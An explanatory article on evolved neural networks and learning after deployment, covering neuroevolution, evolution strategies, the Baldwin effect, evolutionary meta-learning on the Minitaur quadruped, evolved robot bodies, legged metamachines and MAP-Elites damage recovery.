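# Evolved neural networks, fast learning in robots, and the safety of machines that adapt after deployment

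## What is an evolved neural network, and what is learning after deployment?

An evolved neural network is one that a computer has found through a process loosely modelled on natural selection. The computer generates many candidate networks, scores each one on a task, and builds new candidates from those that scored well. Researchers call this neuroevolution. Learning after deployment is any change in a system's behaviour that comes from its own experience once people are using it.

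Robotics combines the two ideas. Engineers want a robot that can cope within minutes with a damaged leg, a weak battery or a slippery floor. One way to get it is to run an evolutionary search before deployment that selects for the ability to learn. The drawback is that, because the robot keeps learning, its behaviour after a month of use may differ from what its makers tested.

### Networks, policies and training

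A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first neuron affects the second. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and its own constant, then applies a fixed function to the total and sends on the result. One common function changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive totals unchanged.

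In the simplest networks, signals run one way, from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections that loop back. *The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on neuroevolution, describes how such a network combines each new input with a "hidden state" left over from the previous moment. The hidden state serves as a short-term memory and keeps changing while the network runs, even if the weights stay fixed.

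A policy is a network that turns what a machine senses into what it does. In *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2020) worked with the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. Its policy takes in the body's tilt and the motors' angles, and outputs the desired swing and extension of each leg. The Minitaur is an embodied system, meaning that its policy controls a body. Each action therefore alters what the robot senses next, and a bad action can break something. Researchers often use simulated bodies too, because they are cheap and don't need repairs.

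Most networks get their weights by gradient descent. The developer defines an error, such as the distance between the network's answer and the right one, and the computer works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. The computer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times. The method requires the error to be calculated from the weights through a series of smooth functions.

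Reinforcement learning trains a walking robot with a reward, such as distance covered minus energy used, because there is no list of correct actions to learn from. The robot acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Many reinforcement learning methods still use gradients, which they estimate by adding some randomness to the actions and observing which variations lead to higher rewards.

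### Two ways to evolve a network

Evolutionary methods need only a score for each candidate, called its fitness. They don't use any information about how the score arose, so it can be based on anything measurable, such as whether a robot fell over.

A genetic algorithm (GA) keeps a population of networks. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately plain version:

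1. Create N networks with random weights.
2. Run each network on the task and record its fitness.
3. Keep the T fittest networks as parents and discard the rest.
4. Make N − 1 children. For each child, pick a parent at random, copy its weights and add a small random number to every one of them.
5. Carry the best network over unchanged.
6. Go back to step 2.

In step 5, a mediocre network can have one good run by luck, so Such and colleagues gave the ten best networks thirty extra runs each and kept the one with the highest average. For simplicity, they left out a step that many genetic algorithms include, mixing the weights of two parents. With populations of a thousand networks, this procedure evolved networks of more than four million weights that played Atari video games from the raw screen image.

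An evolution strategy (ES) keeps a single network and moves it. Write θ for the network's weights, taken together as one long list, and F for fitness. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the following steps:

1. Draw n random perturbations ε₁, …, εₙ, each as long as θ.
2. Score n altered copies of the network. Copy i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the alteration.
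3. Update the weights: θ ← θ + (α/nσ) Σ F(θ+σεᵢ)εᵢ, where α sets the size of the step.

The formula multiplies each perturbation by its score, adds up the products, and moves θ in the resulting direction. For example, suppose a network has one weight, θ = 1, and its fitness is −(θ−2)², so the best weight is 2. Suppose also that σ = 0.1 and there are two perturbations, ε = +1 and ε = −1.

- The first copy has the weight 1.1 and scores −(1.1−2)² = −0.81.
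- The second copy has the weight 0.9 and scores −(0.9−2)² = −1.21.
- Each score times its ε, summed, gives −0.81 + 1.21 = 0.40.
- Dividing by nσ = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 gives an estimated slope of 2.0.

Calculus also gives a slope of 2 for −(θ−2)² at θ = 1. With α = 0.1, the weight moves to 1 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.2, and fitness rises from −1 to −0.64. In a second round, starting from 1.2, the slope is 1.6 and the weight moves to 1.36. The estimate is exact here because the fitness curve is a parabola and the two perturbations are equal and opposite, but on a real task it is only approximate.

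Without the mirrored perturbation, the formula would use only ε = +1, giving −0.81/0.1 = −8.1 and moving the weight in the wrong direction, because every score in this example is negative. Such errors cancel out over many random draws, but slowly. Salimans and colleagues always tested perturbations in pairs, +ε and −ε, to reduce this noise. They also replaced the raw scores with ranks so that one outlier could not dominate a step.

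Given the same two copies, a genetic algorithm that kept one parent would keep 1.1 and discard 0.9. The evolution strategy uses both, since a bad score also helps determine which way to move the weights. A subtler difference is that an evolution strategy raises the average score of slightly altered networks around θ, which favours weights that still work after a small disturbance.

The method is also easy to run on many computers in parallel. If each computer knows the seeds the others use to generate random numbers, it can reconstruct what they tried, so they only have to exchange scores. Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 parallel workers to train a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes.

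### The outer loop and the inner loop

In both algorithms described so far, a candidate's weights stay fixed while the computer scores it. Evolving a network that learns also requires giving each candidate a chance to learn before its score counts. This creates two loops. The outer loop is the slow evolutionary search over many candidates, which normally ends before deployment. The inner loop is the learning that one candidate does during its working life.

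*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm for this. For every candidate, the computer draws a batch of tasks. For each task, it makes a fresh copy of the candidate's starting weights, trains the copy for a fixed number of gradient steps, and scores it. The candidate's fitness is the sum of these scores. The computer then discards the trained copies, and the next generation inherits only the starting weights and the learning procedure's settings, such as step size, with random changes.

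Researchers discard the trained weights deliberately, so that every generation has to learn afresh and selection keeps favouring candidates that learn well. Biologists call this indirect influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. The alternative is to start offspring from their parents' trained weights. Researchers call this Lamarckian, after the biologist Lamarck, who believed that animals inherit what their parents acquired during their lives.

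Selection after learning can favour quite different candidates from selection at birth. Let f(θ, T) be the score of weights θ on task T, and let U(θ, T) be the weights a network has after starting from θ and learning on that task. Selection at birth favours the θ with the highest average f(θ, T), while selection after learning favours the θ with the highest average f(U(θ, T), T). Song and colleagues call the difference between the two scores, f(U(θ, T), T) − f(θ, T), the adaptation gap. Suppose one robot scores 60 at birth and 65 after learning, while another scores 20 at birth and 90 after learning. Selection at birth keeps the first robot. Selection after learning keeps the second robot, even though it performs much worse when released.

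Fernando and colleagues used a task that shows this without a robot. In each lifetime, a network had to reproduce one wave whose height and offset the computer drew at random. A network with fixed weights can do no better than produce the average of all the waves, which fits hardly any of them. The networks that could learn got ten points on the wave and five steps of gradient descent. After many generations, the starting network produced a wave before any learning, usually the wrong one, but five steps were enough to turn it into a good fit.

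In a stable environment, evolution can eventually build in the right behaviour and make learning unnecessary, because learning takes time and an inborn answer does not. Where tasks vary from one lifetime to the next, no inborn answer scores well, and Fernando and colleagues found that selection for fast learning persisted throughout. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) reports something similar for evolved computer programs, which are not neural networks. The accuracy that learning added tended to grow over a hundred generations.

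The inner loop can learn without gradients, through simple trial-and-error search or a Hebbian rule, which changes a connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins. The outer loop can also evolve things other than starting weights. In *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026), it searches over robot bodies while the inner loop finds a way to control each new one. *Evolving Afferent Architectures* (2026) uses the outer loop to evolve the settings of a system of damage signals. The policy learns from these signals, and the outer loop then selects on task performance minus a penalty for accumulated damage, measured after learning ends.

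All this takes more computing time, because each candidate now has to run and learn for a while before it gets a score. *Generational Replacement and Learning* reviews earlier experiments in which adding learning had a clear benefit when researchers compared robots generation by generation, but not when they counted every trial.

John Holland introduced genetic algorithms in the 1970s, and evolution strategies, which *The Basics* credits to the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg, date from about the same time. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed in a small simulation that learning can speed up evolution even though offspring inherit nothing that was learned. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992) combined the two processes in a simulated ecosystem. During the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics evolved controllers for small physical robots,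 mostly using tiny networks. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI and Such and colleagues at Uber scaled up evolutionary methods. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, later used an evolution strategy to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of weights, and Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, tested a variant that needs less computation on models with up to 14 billion weights.

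### Stability, plasticity and forgetting

Continual learning is learning that goes on after deployment and builds on earlier learning. It requires both stability, the ability to keep old skills while learning new ones, and plasticity, the ability to learn something new. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) argue that these requirements conflict in both brains and artificial networks, because a system with too much plasticity constantly loses what it had stored and one with too much stability cannot learn anything new.

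Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of an old skill when a network learns a new one. Suppose the one-weight network from above has reached θ = 2, the best weight for its first task, and now trains on a second task where fitness is −(θ−5)². Training moves the weight to 5, which solves the second task but lowers the score on the first from 0 to −9. A large network has more weights, and one setting of them can sometimes serve both tasks, but ordinary training on the second task does not steer the network towards such a setting. Catastrophic forgetting also affects language models, and *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a persistent problem when developers adapt a model to one new subject after another.

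*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) discusses forgetting alongside the opposite failure, loss of plasticity, in which changes left by earlier learning make a network less and less able to learn anything more. It also warns against confusing stability with immutability. A network whose weights never change forgets nothing, but it cannot correct its mistakes.

To compare methods, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, train a policy on a series of tasks and measure its plasticity and forgetting. Plasticity is the policy's score on each task at the end of training on that task. Forgetting is how much of that score is lost by the end of the series. They subtract forgetting from plasticity to get a single figure for the trade-off. A policy that reaches 0.9 on a task and later falls to 0.3 has forgotten 0.6,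 so its figure is 0.3. A policy that only reaches 0.4 but keeps it gets a higher figure, 0.4. Because a weak learner can score higher in this way, it makes sense to read the single figure alongside plasticity and forgetting.

Other studies define plasticity differently, so results are not always comparable. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, measures whether a model that has already trained for a long time still improves after a fixed amount of further training on new material.

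### Three levels of continual learning

A system can learn after deployment without any change to its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of learning by where the new information ends up. Its examples are mostly language models, but there are similar cases in robots.

At the first level, information builds up within one session and disappears when the session ends. A chatbot learns this way when it follows an instruction from earlier in the same conversation. A robot can do so by keeping a running estimate of its circumstances. Song and colleagues describe earlier policies that take an extra input representing physical conditions, which the robot infers from its own recent movements. The robot's gait changes with this estimate, while the weights stay fixed.

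The second level adds stored information that lasts beyond the session. Some chatbots appear to remember their users from one week to the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, explains that these systems keep notes in a separate database and consult them as needed. A robot can carry a behaviour map, which is a stored table of many behaviours and the predicted performance of each. After damage, the robot tries some of these behaviours, records how well they worked and uses the results to choose the next one. This example fits the second level only loosely, because most of the map exists before the robot enters service.

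The weights themselves change only at the third level. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, a low battery and a 500-gram load on one side made the Minitaur turn when it should have walked straight. It adjusted its policy's weights using fifty short trials, 150 seconds of data in all. Among language models, Transformer cites Titans as an example, a Google design in which a small memory module updates its own weights while the model runs and the much larger core stays frozen.

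A frozen model is one whose weights do not change after release. Freezing prevents only the third level of learning, so a frozen model can still behave differently after a long conversation or a month of accumulated notes. A single system can combine several levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the first two levels as already widely used in AI products, and changing weights after release as a subject of research.

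## How can evolution produce a robot that learns faster?

Evolutionary search can help a robot learn faster by giving it starting weights that need little adjustment, or a body that is easy to control. In both cases, learning affects which robots the search selects (the Baldwin effect), even though offspring inherit nothing their parents learned.

### How learning guides evolution

Hinton and Nowlan built their 1987 simulation around a problem that evolution could hardly solve alone. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, and one gene controls each connection. The network is useful only if all 20 connections are right, so a network with 19 right is worth no more than one with none.

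Suppose first that organisms cannot learn. Each gene is either 1 (the connection is present) or 0 (it is absent), which allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different networks, and only one of them works. Evolution usually works by keeping small improvements, but here no network is a small improvement on another. A population of 1,000 would need more than a thousand generations to produce as many organisms as there are possible networks. Even if one organism had the working network, its descendants probably would not keep it, because breeding with an ordinary mate would break up the combination of genes. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, evolution without learning never solved the problem.

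They then added a third kind of gene, written ?, which leaves its connection open for the organism to set during its life. The organism learns only by guessing. On each trial it sets all its open connections at random, and if it finds the working network, it keeps those settings. Houghton (2024) restates the details in *Cooperation as well as learning*. The population has 1,000 organisms, each with 1,000 trials per life. At the start, half of all genes are open, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. The sooner an organism succeeds, the more likely it is to become a parent.

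For simplicity, let 1 be the right value for every gene. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed. An organism with k open genes and the rest set to 1 has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of success on each trial, so its chance of succeeding at least once in a lifetime of 1,000 trials is 1 − (1 − 1/2ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Open genes (the rest correct) | Chance per trial | Chance within 1,000 trials | Average number of trials needed |
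|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1,048,576 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | 1,024 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | almost 100% | 32 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | almost 100% | 4 |

Learning lets selection favor organisms that have only some of the correct genes. An organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones has a 62% chance of success, but it would be worthless if it could not learn. A child with one more correct gene needs half as many trials on average to succeed, which makes it more likely to breed. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

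The search also has a starting point, because about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes. Each gene in that generation has a 75% chance of not being 0, and 1,000 × 0.75²⁰ ≈ 3.2. According to Houghton, the wrong genes are gone from the population by about generation 20. Roughly 55% of genes are then correct and 45% are still open, and these proportions stay the same afterward.

Evolution has therefore fixed part of the answer and left the rest to learning. Hinton and Nowlan argue that fixing the last few genes brings little benefit, since an organism can find those settings in a handful of trials. That explanation works for the last two or three genes, but 45% of the 20 genes are still open, and finding the right settings for those nine takes 512 trials on average. Another likely reason is that by then almost every organism has the same genes open, so there is little variation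 for selection to act on.

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning reduces the number of organisms needed to find a good network, but not the number of trials. A generation of 1,000 organisms can make up to a million random guesses, about as many as there are possible networks, and random guessing alone could have found the answer sooner. Their case for learning depends on a trial taking much less time and far fewer resources than producing a new organism. They also accept that learning adds little where small inherited improvements already lead to a good solution.

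Hinton and Nowlan mention in a footnote that their organisms must also be able to recognise the working network when they find it, so that they can stop changing their settings. A robot that learns after deployment also needs some measure of how well it is doing.

### Evolving the starting weights

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, the right network is the same in every generation. A robot's circumstances change, so the designer wants starting weights from which the robot can reach many different solutions quickly. In the notation used earlier, where U(θ, T) is the result of adapting weights θ to conditions T, the outer loop looks for the θ that maximises

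F(θ) = the average of f(U(θ, T), T) over many conditions T.

When a robot can learn, the best starting point may not work under any of the conditions it will face. Suppose a robot has a single weight, which must be within 0.5 of the right value or the robot falls. The right value is 0 on a third of days and 4 on the rest. The best fixed weight is 4, which works on two days out of three. But if the robot can move its weight by up to 2 during its working life, the best starting weight is 2. It falls at first every day, but it can reach either 0 or 4, so after some practice it always walks.

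Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced a widely used way to find such starting points in 2017. Their method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), uses gradients in both loops. This causes a difficulty in the outer loop, even with a single weight. If the robot adapts by one gradient step of size α, its new weight is θ + αf′(θ), where f′ is the slope of the score. To improve the starting weight, the computer needs to know how the score after adaptation changes with θ. By the chain rule, that is

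f′(θ + αf′(θ)) × (1 + αf″(θ)).

The last term, f″, is a second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. Nobody has a formula for f for a walking robot, so the computer has to estimate these quantities from trial runs, whose results vary a good deal by chance. Estimates of the second derivative are especially unreliable. *ES-MAML* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original MAML code calculated this term incorrectly for reinforcement learning, and that even correct calculations can be noisy enough to hinder training.

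Their own method, ES-MAML, replaces the outer loop's gradient with an evolution strategy. It treats adaptation and scoring together as a sealed box, with starting weights going in and a score coming out:

1. Draw n sets of conditions, T₁, …, Tₙ, and n random perturbations, ε₁, …, εₙ.
2. For each pair, make two altered copies of the starting weights, θ + σεᵢ and θ − σεᵢ.
3. Let both copies adapt to conditions Tᵢ, and then score them. Call the scores vᵢ⁺ and vᵢ⁻.
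4. Update the starting weights: θ ← θ + (β/σn) Σ ½(vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻)εᵢ, where β sets the size of the step.
5. Discard the adapted copies and go back to step 1.

Apart from the adaptation in step 3, this is the evolution strategy described earlier, with mirrored perturbations. The method doesn't require calculating how the learning depends on the starting weights, so the inner loop can use any procedure, including one that has no gradient.

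### Learning from noisy trials

Song and colleagues chose a form of trial and error called hill-climbing for the four-legged Minitaur. In basic hill-climbing, the robot makes a random change to its weights, tests it, and keeps it if the score goes up. If every trial gave an exact score, the robot could never end up worse than it began.

In real trials, the same policy can do well on one run and badly on the next because a foot lands slightly differently, a motor warms up or the battery runs down. Averaging several runs of each candidate gives a more reliable score but uses up trials. With 50 trials and ten runs per candidate, the robot could test only five new sets of weights.

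Song and colleagues used batch hill-climbing instead. In each round, the robot makes ten randomly altered copies of its current weights and tries each once. It switches to the best copy if that copy beats its current weights, and otherwise keeps its current weights. Over five rounds, it tests 50 new sets of weights in 50 trials.

An unlucky fall now does little harm, because it removes only one of the round's ten candidates. Song and colleagues proved a bound on how far the method falls short of the best weights on average, even if some candidates in every round get arbitrarily bad scores by accident. The proof assumes that the score has a single smooth peak and that luck can raise a candidate's score by only a limited amount. The second assumption suits walking, since a bad policy is unlikely to walk well by chance.

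In a simulation with random pushes and sensor noise, batch hill-climbing and averaging ended with similar scores, although batch hill-climbing usually gained more from adaptation. On a simpler task, steering a point around a plane with noisy observations, batch hill-climbing ended with clearly better scores.

### The test on a real quadruped

Song and colleagues trained the starting weights entirely in simulation, using 300 parallel workers. They varied the robot's body mass between 75% and 150% of normal, its battery voltage between 14.8 and 16.8 volts, and its motor strength between 70% and 100%. They also varied friction, leg mass and control delay. The policy was small, with fewer than 130 parameters according to Song and Yang's Google blog post, *Exploring Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Robotics* (2020).

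They then gave the physical robot two problems. The first was the weak battery and uneven load described earlier. They cut the power supply from 16.8 to 10 volts. The load, about 8% of the robot's mass, made it lean and veer to the right. For the second problem, they replaced its rubber feet with tennis balls, which made it slip constantly.

The robot had 50 three-second trials on each problem. With the weight and the weak battery, adaptation doubled its total reward. Song and Yang report that it walked straighter after 30 trials, and that after 50 it no longer leaned and could walk further. It also walked much further on tennis balls than it had before adapting.

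Song and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. The first was domain randomisation, which trains a fixed policy across many simulated conditions so that it copes reasonably well with all of them. The evolved policy did about as well as the fixed one before adaptation and much better after it. The ability to learn therefore did little to reduce the robot's initial performance, at least on these two problems. The real robot did not come close to the extreme case of the weight that starts at 2 and always falls.

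The second alternative was gradient-based MAML, which used the same 50 trials for two gradient steps of 25 trials each. It began at a similar level, but adapting did not help with the weight and weak battery, and it made the robot perform worse on tennis balls. Adaptation by gradients also failed in simulation, where the best gradient-trained policy was one that did not adapt. Song and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradient estimates. Gradient-based MAML also has to randomise the robot's actions to explore, which adds to the noise. Hill-climbing instead varies the weights between trials, and within a trial the policy always responds to the same readings in the same way.

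This is good evidence that an evolved starting point can help a physical robot adapt within minutes, but it comes from only one type of robot and two problems in a laboratory. During adaptation, a cable connected the Minitaur to a workstation that ran its control loop, and a motion-capture system tracked its position to calculate the reward. A robot working outdoors would need another way to measure how far and how fast it had walked.

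### Evolving the body

A robot's body can also make learning easier. A robot with a low, wide stance stays upright even if its policy is poor, so it can spend its early trials learning to move forward. A tall robot on narrow feet has to learn to balance at the same time.

*The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) compares two evolutionary searches over simulated modular robots. In one, each new robot learned to control its body before it was scored, and in the other it did not. The search with learning took eight generations to reach a walking speed that the other reached in 21. Robots also gained more from learning in later generations, which suggests that the search was finding bodies that were easier to learn with. Counting generations again leaves out the extra trials that learning takes.

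*Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger experiment, run entirely in simulation. The robots have a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, joined by motorised hinges. Mutations can add or remove limbs, change their size and density, or alter how the joints move. Every body has to be symmetrical from left to right, which makes balancing easier. The rules still allow about 10¹⁸ different bodies.

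The search began with 576 random bodies. A separate neural network learned to control each one by reinforcement learning, over five million interactions with the simulated world. The fitness of a body was its average reward near the end of that training. The computer then repeated the following cycle:

1. Pick four bodies at random from the population.
2. Copy the fittest of the four, with a mutation.
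3. Give the new body a network with random weights, and train it for five million interactions.
4. Add the new body to the population and remove the oldest one.

Because of step 3, a new robot inherits only its parent's body, so any improvement in learning from one generation to the next has to come from the body's shape and mechanics. Gupta and colleagues ran 288 of these cycles in parallel on 1,152 processors. A full run covered about ten generations and 4,000 bodies, and took less than 16 hours.

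They ran the search in three settings: flat ground, rough ground with hills, steps and rubble, and rough ground where the robot also had to push a box. They measured learning speed by how much training the best 100 robots needed to reach a score that a quarter of the first bodies had beaten. In all three settings, the average amount of training needed fell by half within ten generations. In one family of robots from the flat ground, the eighth generation matched the first generation's final score in a fifth of the time and went on to reach twice that score.

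Gupta and colleagues stress that they never selected for learning speed, because fitness depended only on performance at the end of training. They call the evolution of faster learning without such selection a stronger form of the Baldwin effect than earlier researchers had proposed. But every robot had the same limited amount of training, and fast learners get further in that time, so selecting for final performance indirectly favours them.

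The bodies may also explain the result. Over the generations they became more stable and used less energy per unit of mass, though fitness did not reward either trait directly. Bodies that used less energy also learned faster and scored higher. This fits the idea that a good body's mechanics handle part of the control, but the correlation does not establish that efficiency itself speeds up learning.

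Gupta and colleagues then trained the ten best bodies from each environment on eight tasks that had not been used during evolution, such as climbing a slope, getting past obstacles and moving a ball. Each robot again started with random weights. Bodies that had evolved to push a box over rough ground did better than bodies that had evolved on flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. The advantage was larger when the robots had only one million interactions to learn from.

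These robots still needed hundreds of thousands or millions of interactions to learn a task from scratch, whereas the Minitaur adjusted an existing skill in 50 short trials. Halving the number of interactions needed to learn from scratch saves a lot of computing, but it would not make a robot adapt within minutes. Gupta and colleagues did not combine an evolved body with evolved starting weights, and they tested their robots only in simulation.

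### The legged metamachines

In March 2026, a Northwestern University team led by Sam Kriegman published work in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on physical robots it calls legged metamachines. Each robot is made of identical modules. A module is about half a metre long and consists of two rods joined by a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a small computer. It can roll and jump by itself, or join others to form a larger robot in which it serves as a leg, a spine or a tail.

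Northwestern University's announcement, *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), describes an evolutionary algorithm that bred new designs by combining and mutating old ones. The technical supplement to *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of search. Two modules can join in 435 distinct ways, and five in roughly 10¹¹. The team generated 500,000 random designs and used them to train a neural network to compress a design into eight numbers and turn eight numbers back into a design. They searched this smaller space by Bayesian optimisation, in which the computer builds a statistical model of how well untested designs are likely to perform, tests a promising one and updates the model with the result.

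"Evolved" describes these bodies only loosely, because Bayesian optimisation has no parents or offspring, but the search does have an outer and an inner loop. For each candidate body, the computer trained a new policy by reinforcement learning for 400,000 steps, then scored the body on its average reward over the last tenth of training. At the robots' 20 steps per second, that is about five and a half hours of simulated practice per body.

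The team then built the best designs with three, four and five modules. They trained policies in simulation for walking, jumping while turning, and getting up after a fall, varying the robots' mass, shape, friction and motors so that the policies would carry over to hardware. The physical robots used these policies with no further training, and ran outdoors over gravel, sand, mud, grass and tree roots. Each module has its own computer, but Yu and colleagues found it more convenient to calculate the movements on a separate computer and send them over Wi-Fi.

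The robot gets up after a fall by switching between two fixed policies, not by adapting. When it detects a fall, it runs the getting-up policy for a set time, between 1.5 and 5 seconds depending on the body, and then goes back to walking.

Yu and colleagues ran the damage experiments on a four-legged robot they had designed by hand. They trained a separate expert policy for each of several injuries, such as the loss of one leg or both hind legs, and then trained a single network to imitate all the experts. The network's input is the last 60 steps (three seconds) of sensor readings and commands, so it can change its behaviour after an injury while its weights stay fixed. In simulation, it nearly always moved faster than the original walking policy, even with injuries missing from its training, such as the loss of two diagonally opposite legs or a dead motor that stayed attached. The team also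 filmed physical robots moving after damage.

The metamachines therefore show that bodies found by a computer search, with policies trained in simulation, can work on rough ground outdoors. All of their learning took place before release, so their weights do not change in service.

### The cost of fast learning

Fast learning after deployment depends on a great deal of computation beforehand. Song and Yang say that training a walking policy from scratch took about 90,000 simulated trials, even on an easier task without noise, compared with the Minitaur's 50. But the Minitaur started from evolved weights. If each of the 300 workers gave one candidate 50 three-second trials, a single update of those weights would use 12.5 hours of simulated walking, and the search needs many updates. Each run by Gupta and colleagues used 4,000 bodies with five million interactions each, for a total of 20 billion.

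This can still be worthwhile for a manufacturer. Simulated trials are cheap, and simulated falls don't break anything. The manufacturer pays for the search once, and every robot it sells can benefit. However, the simulator must resemble the real world closely enough for the starting weights to be useful there.

It also depends on the robot meeting conditions related to those in the search, though they can fall somewhat outside the range it covered. Song and colleagues' Minitaur adapted to a 10-volt supply and a changed distribution of mass at the same time, although 10 volts was far below the lowest voltage in its training and its mass distribution had never been varied. One likely reason is that changes in battery voltage and motor strength had also made the robot veer to one side in simulation, so the search had already favoured starting weights from which it could correct a turn. The experiment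 gives no reason to expect the same success with a quite different problem, such as learning to climb stairs.

A search over robot bodies can only find those that its encoding can represent. Yu and colleagues used a network that compresses each design into eight numbers. When they passed their hand-designed quadruped through it, the reconstructed robot had a longer spine and only one hind leg. They could not find any eight numbers that produced the original, so the search probably could not have discovered it.

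The outer loop can also build in assumptions that nobody intended. Song and colleagues trained the simulated Minitaur in episodes of 500 steps, or three seconds. When they let it walk for 1,000 steps, it tended to fail soon after step 500, because the search had never rewarded it for staying up longer. Fifty adaptation trials at the new length corrected the problem. But the physical robot adapted in trials of only three seconds, so a fault that took a minute to appear would not have affected its score.

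## How can a damaged robot recover in about a minute?

A damaged robot can recover quickly if it has stored many different ways to move and tries a few until one works. The Minitaur needed 50 trials because it had to search for new weights. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a method called Intelligent Trial and Error, which does most of the searching in simulation before the robot enters service. When the paper's six-legged robot lost a leg, it only had to choose among gaits it already had, and it usually found a good one in about a minute.

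### Gaits set by 36 numbers

Each of the robot's gaits is a fixed pattern that the legs repeat whatever the robot senses, and no neural network generates it. Each leg has three motors, and each motor swings back and forth once a second. Three numbers describe the swing: how far the motor turns, when in the cycle it moves, and how much of the cycle it spends in its higher position. The third motor in each leg mirrors the second to keep the lower leg upright, so each leg needs six numbers and all six legs need 36.

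Each of the controller's parameters can take 21 values, which allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ gaits. Cully and colleagues kept the controller simple to make the results easy to interpret. They expected the method to work with other controllers too, including evolved neural networks.

### Filling the behaviour map

An ordinary genetic algorithm tends to produce many near-copies of one good gait. If that gait depends on a leg that later breaks, all the copies fail. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that fills the behaviour map, instead keeps the best gait of each kind. Researchers call this quality-diversity search because it looks for solutions that are both good and different.

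The designer has to decide what counts as a different kind. For the six-legged robot, Cully and colleagues used the share of time that each leg touches the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With six legs, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and each cell can hold one gait. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For the first 400 rounds, create a gait at random. After that, pick a stored gait at random, copy it, and give each of its 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing.
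2. Simulate the new gait for five seconds on an undamaged robot on flat ground.
3. Record how far the robot walks and how long each leg touches the ground.
4. Find the cell that matches these contact times.
5. Store the gait there if the cell is empty or the new gait is faster than the one in it. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 1, for 40 million rounds in all.

A gait competes only with others in its own cell. A fairly slow gait that hardly uses the left middle leg can therefore survive, and it becomes useful if that leg breaks. A changed copy of a gait often falls in a different cell from the original, so a good gait of one kind can lead to a good gait of another. In a comparison over 20 million simulations, MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells with gaits that averaged 0.22 metres per second (m/s). Random gaits filled about 8,600 cells and averaged 0.06 m/s.

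Each full map held about 13,000 gaits and took two weeks to build on a 16-core computer. In *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022), Allard, Smith and colleagues calculate that the same trials on a real robot would take 6.3 years of walking.

### Choosing what to try after damage

When the robot's performance drops by more than a set amount, it starts trying gaits from the map without diagnosing the damage. It chooses which gait to try next using Bayesian optimisation, the method also used to choose bodies for the legged metamachines.

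The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which gives every gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty. At first, the predicted speeds are the ones from simulation. The model assumes that gaits with similar contact times will be affected by damage in similar ways. After the robot has tried one gait, A, the new prediction for any other gait is

old prediction + (correlation with A) × (A's measured speed − A's predicted speed).

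After any number of trials, the updated prediction for gait x is μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p). P(x) is the map's original prediction for x, m lists the measured speeds, and p lists the original predictions for the tested gaits. The vector k holds the correlations between x and the tested gaits. The matrix K holds the tested gaits' correlations with each other, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. Its inverse keeps the formula from double-counting evidence when the robot has tried several similar gaits.

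Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for gait A, 0.28 for B and 0.25 for C. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05 m/s, 0.25 below the prediction. Gait A has a correlation of 0.8 with B and 0.1 with C.

- B's prediction falls to 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08.
- C's prediction falls to 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.225.

The robot therefore tries C next, although B looked better at the start. A single failure can rule out many similar gaits.

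The robot also accounts for uncertainty by picking the gait with the highest μ + κσ, where σ is the uncertainty and κ is its weight. Cully and colleagues set κ to 0.05 for walking. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.6 for B and almost 1 for C, so the totals are 0.11 and about 0.275, and the robot still picks C.

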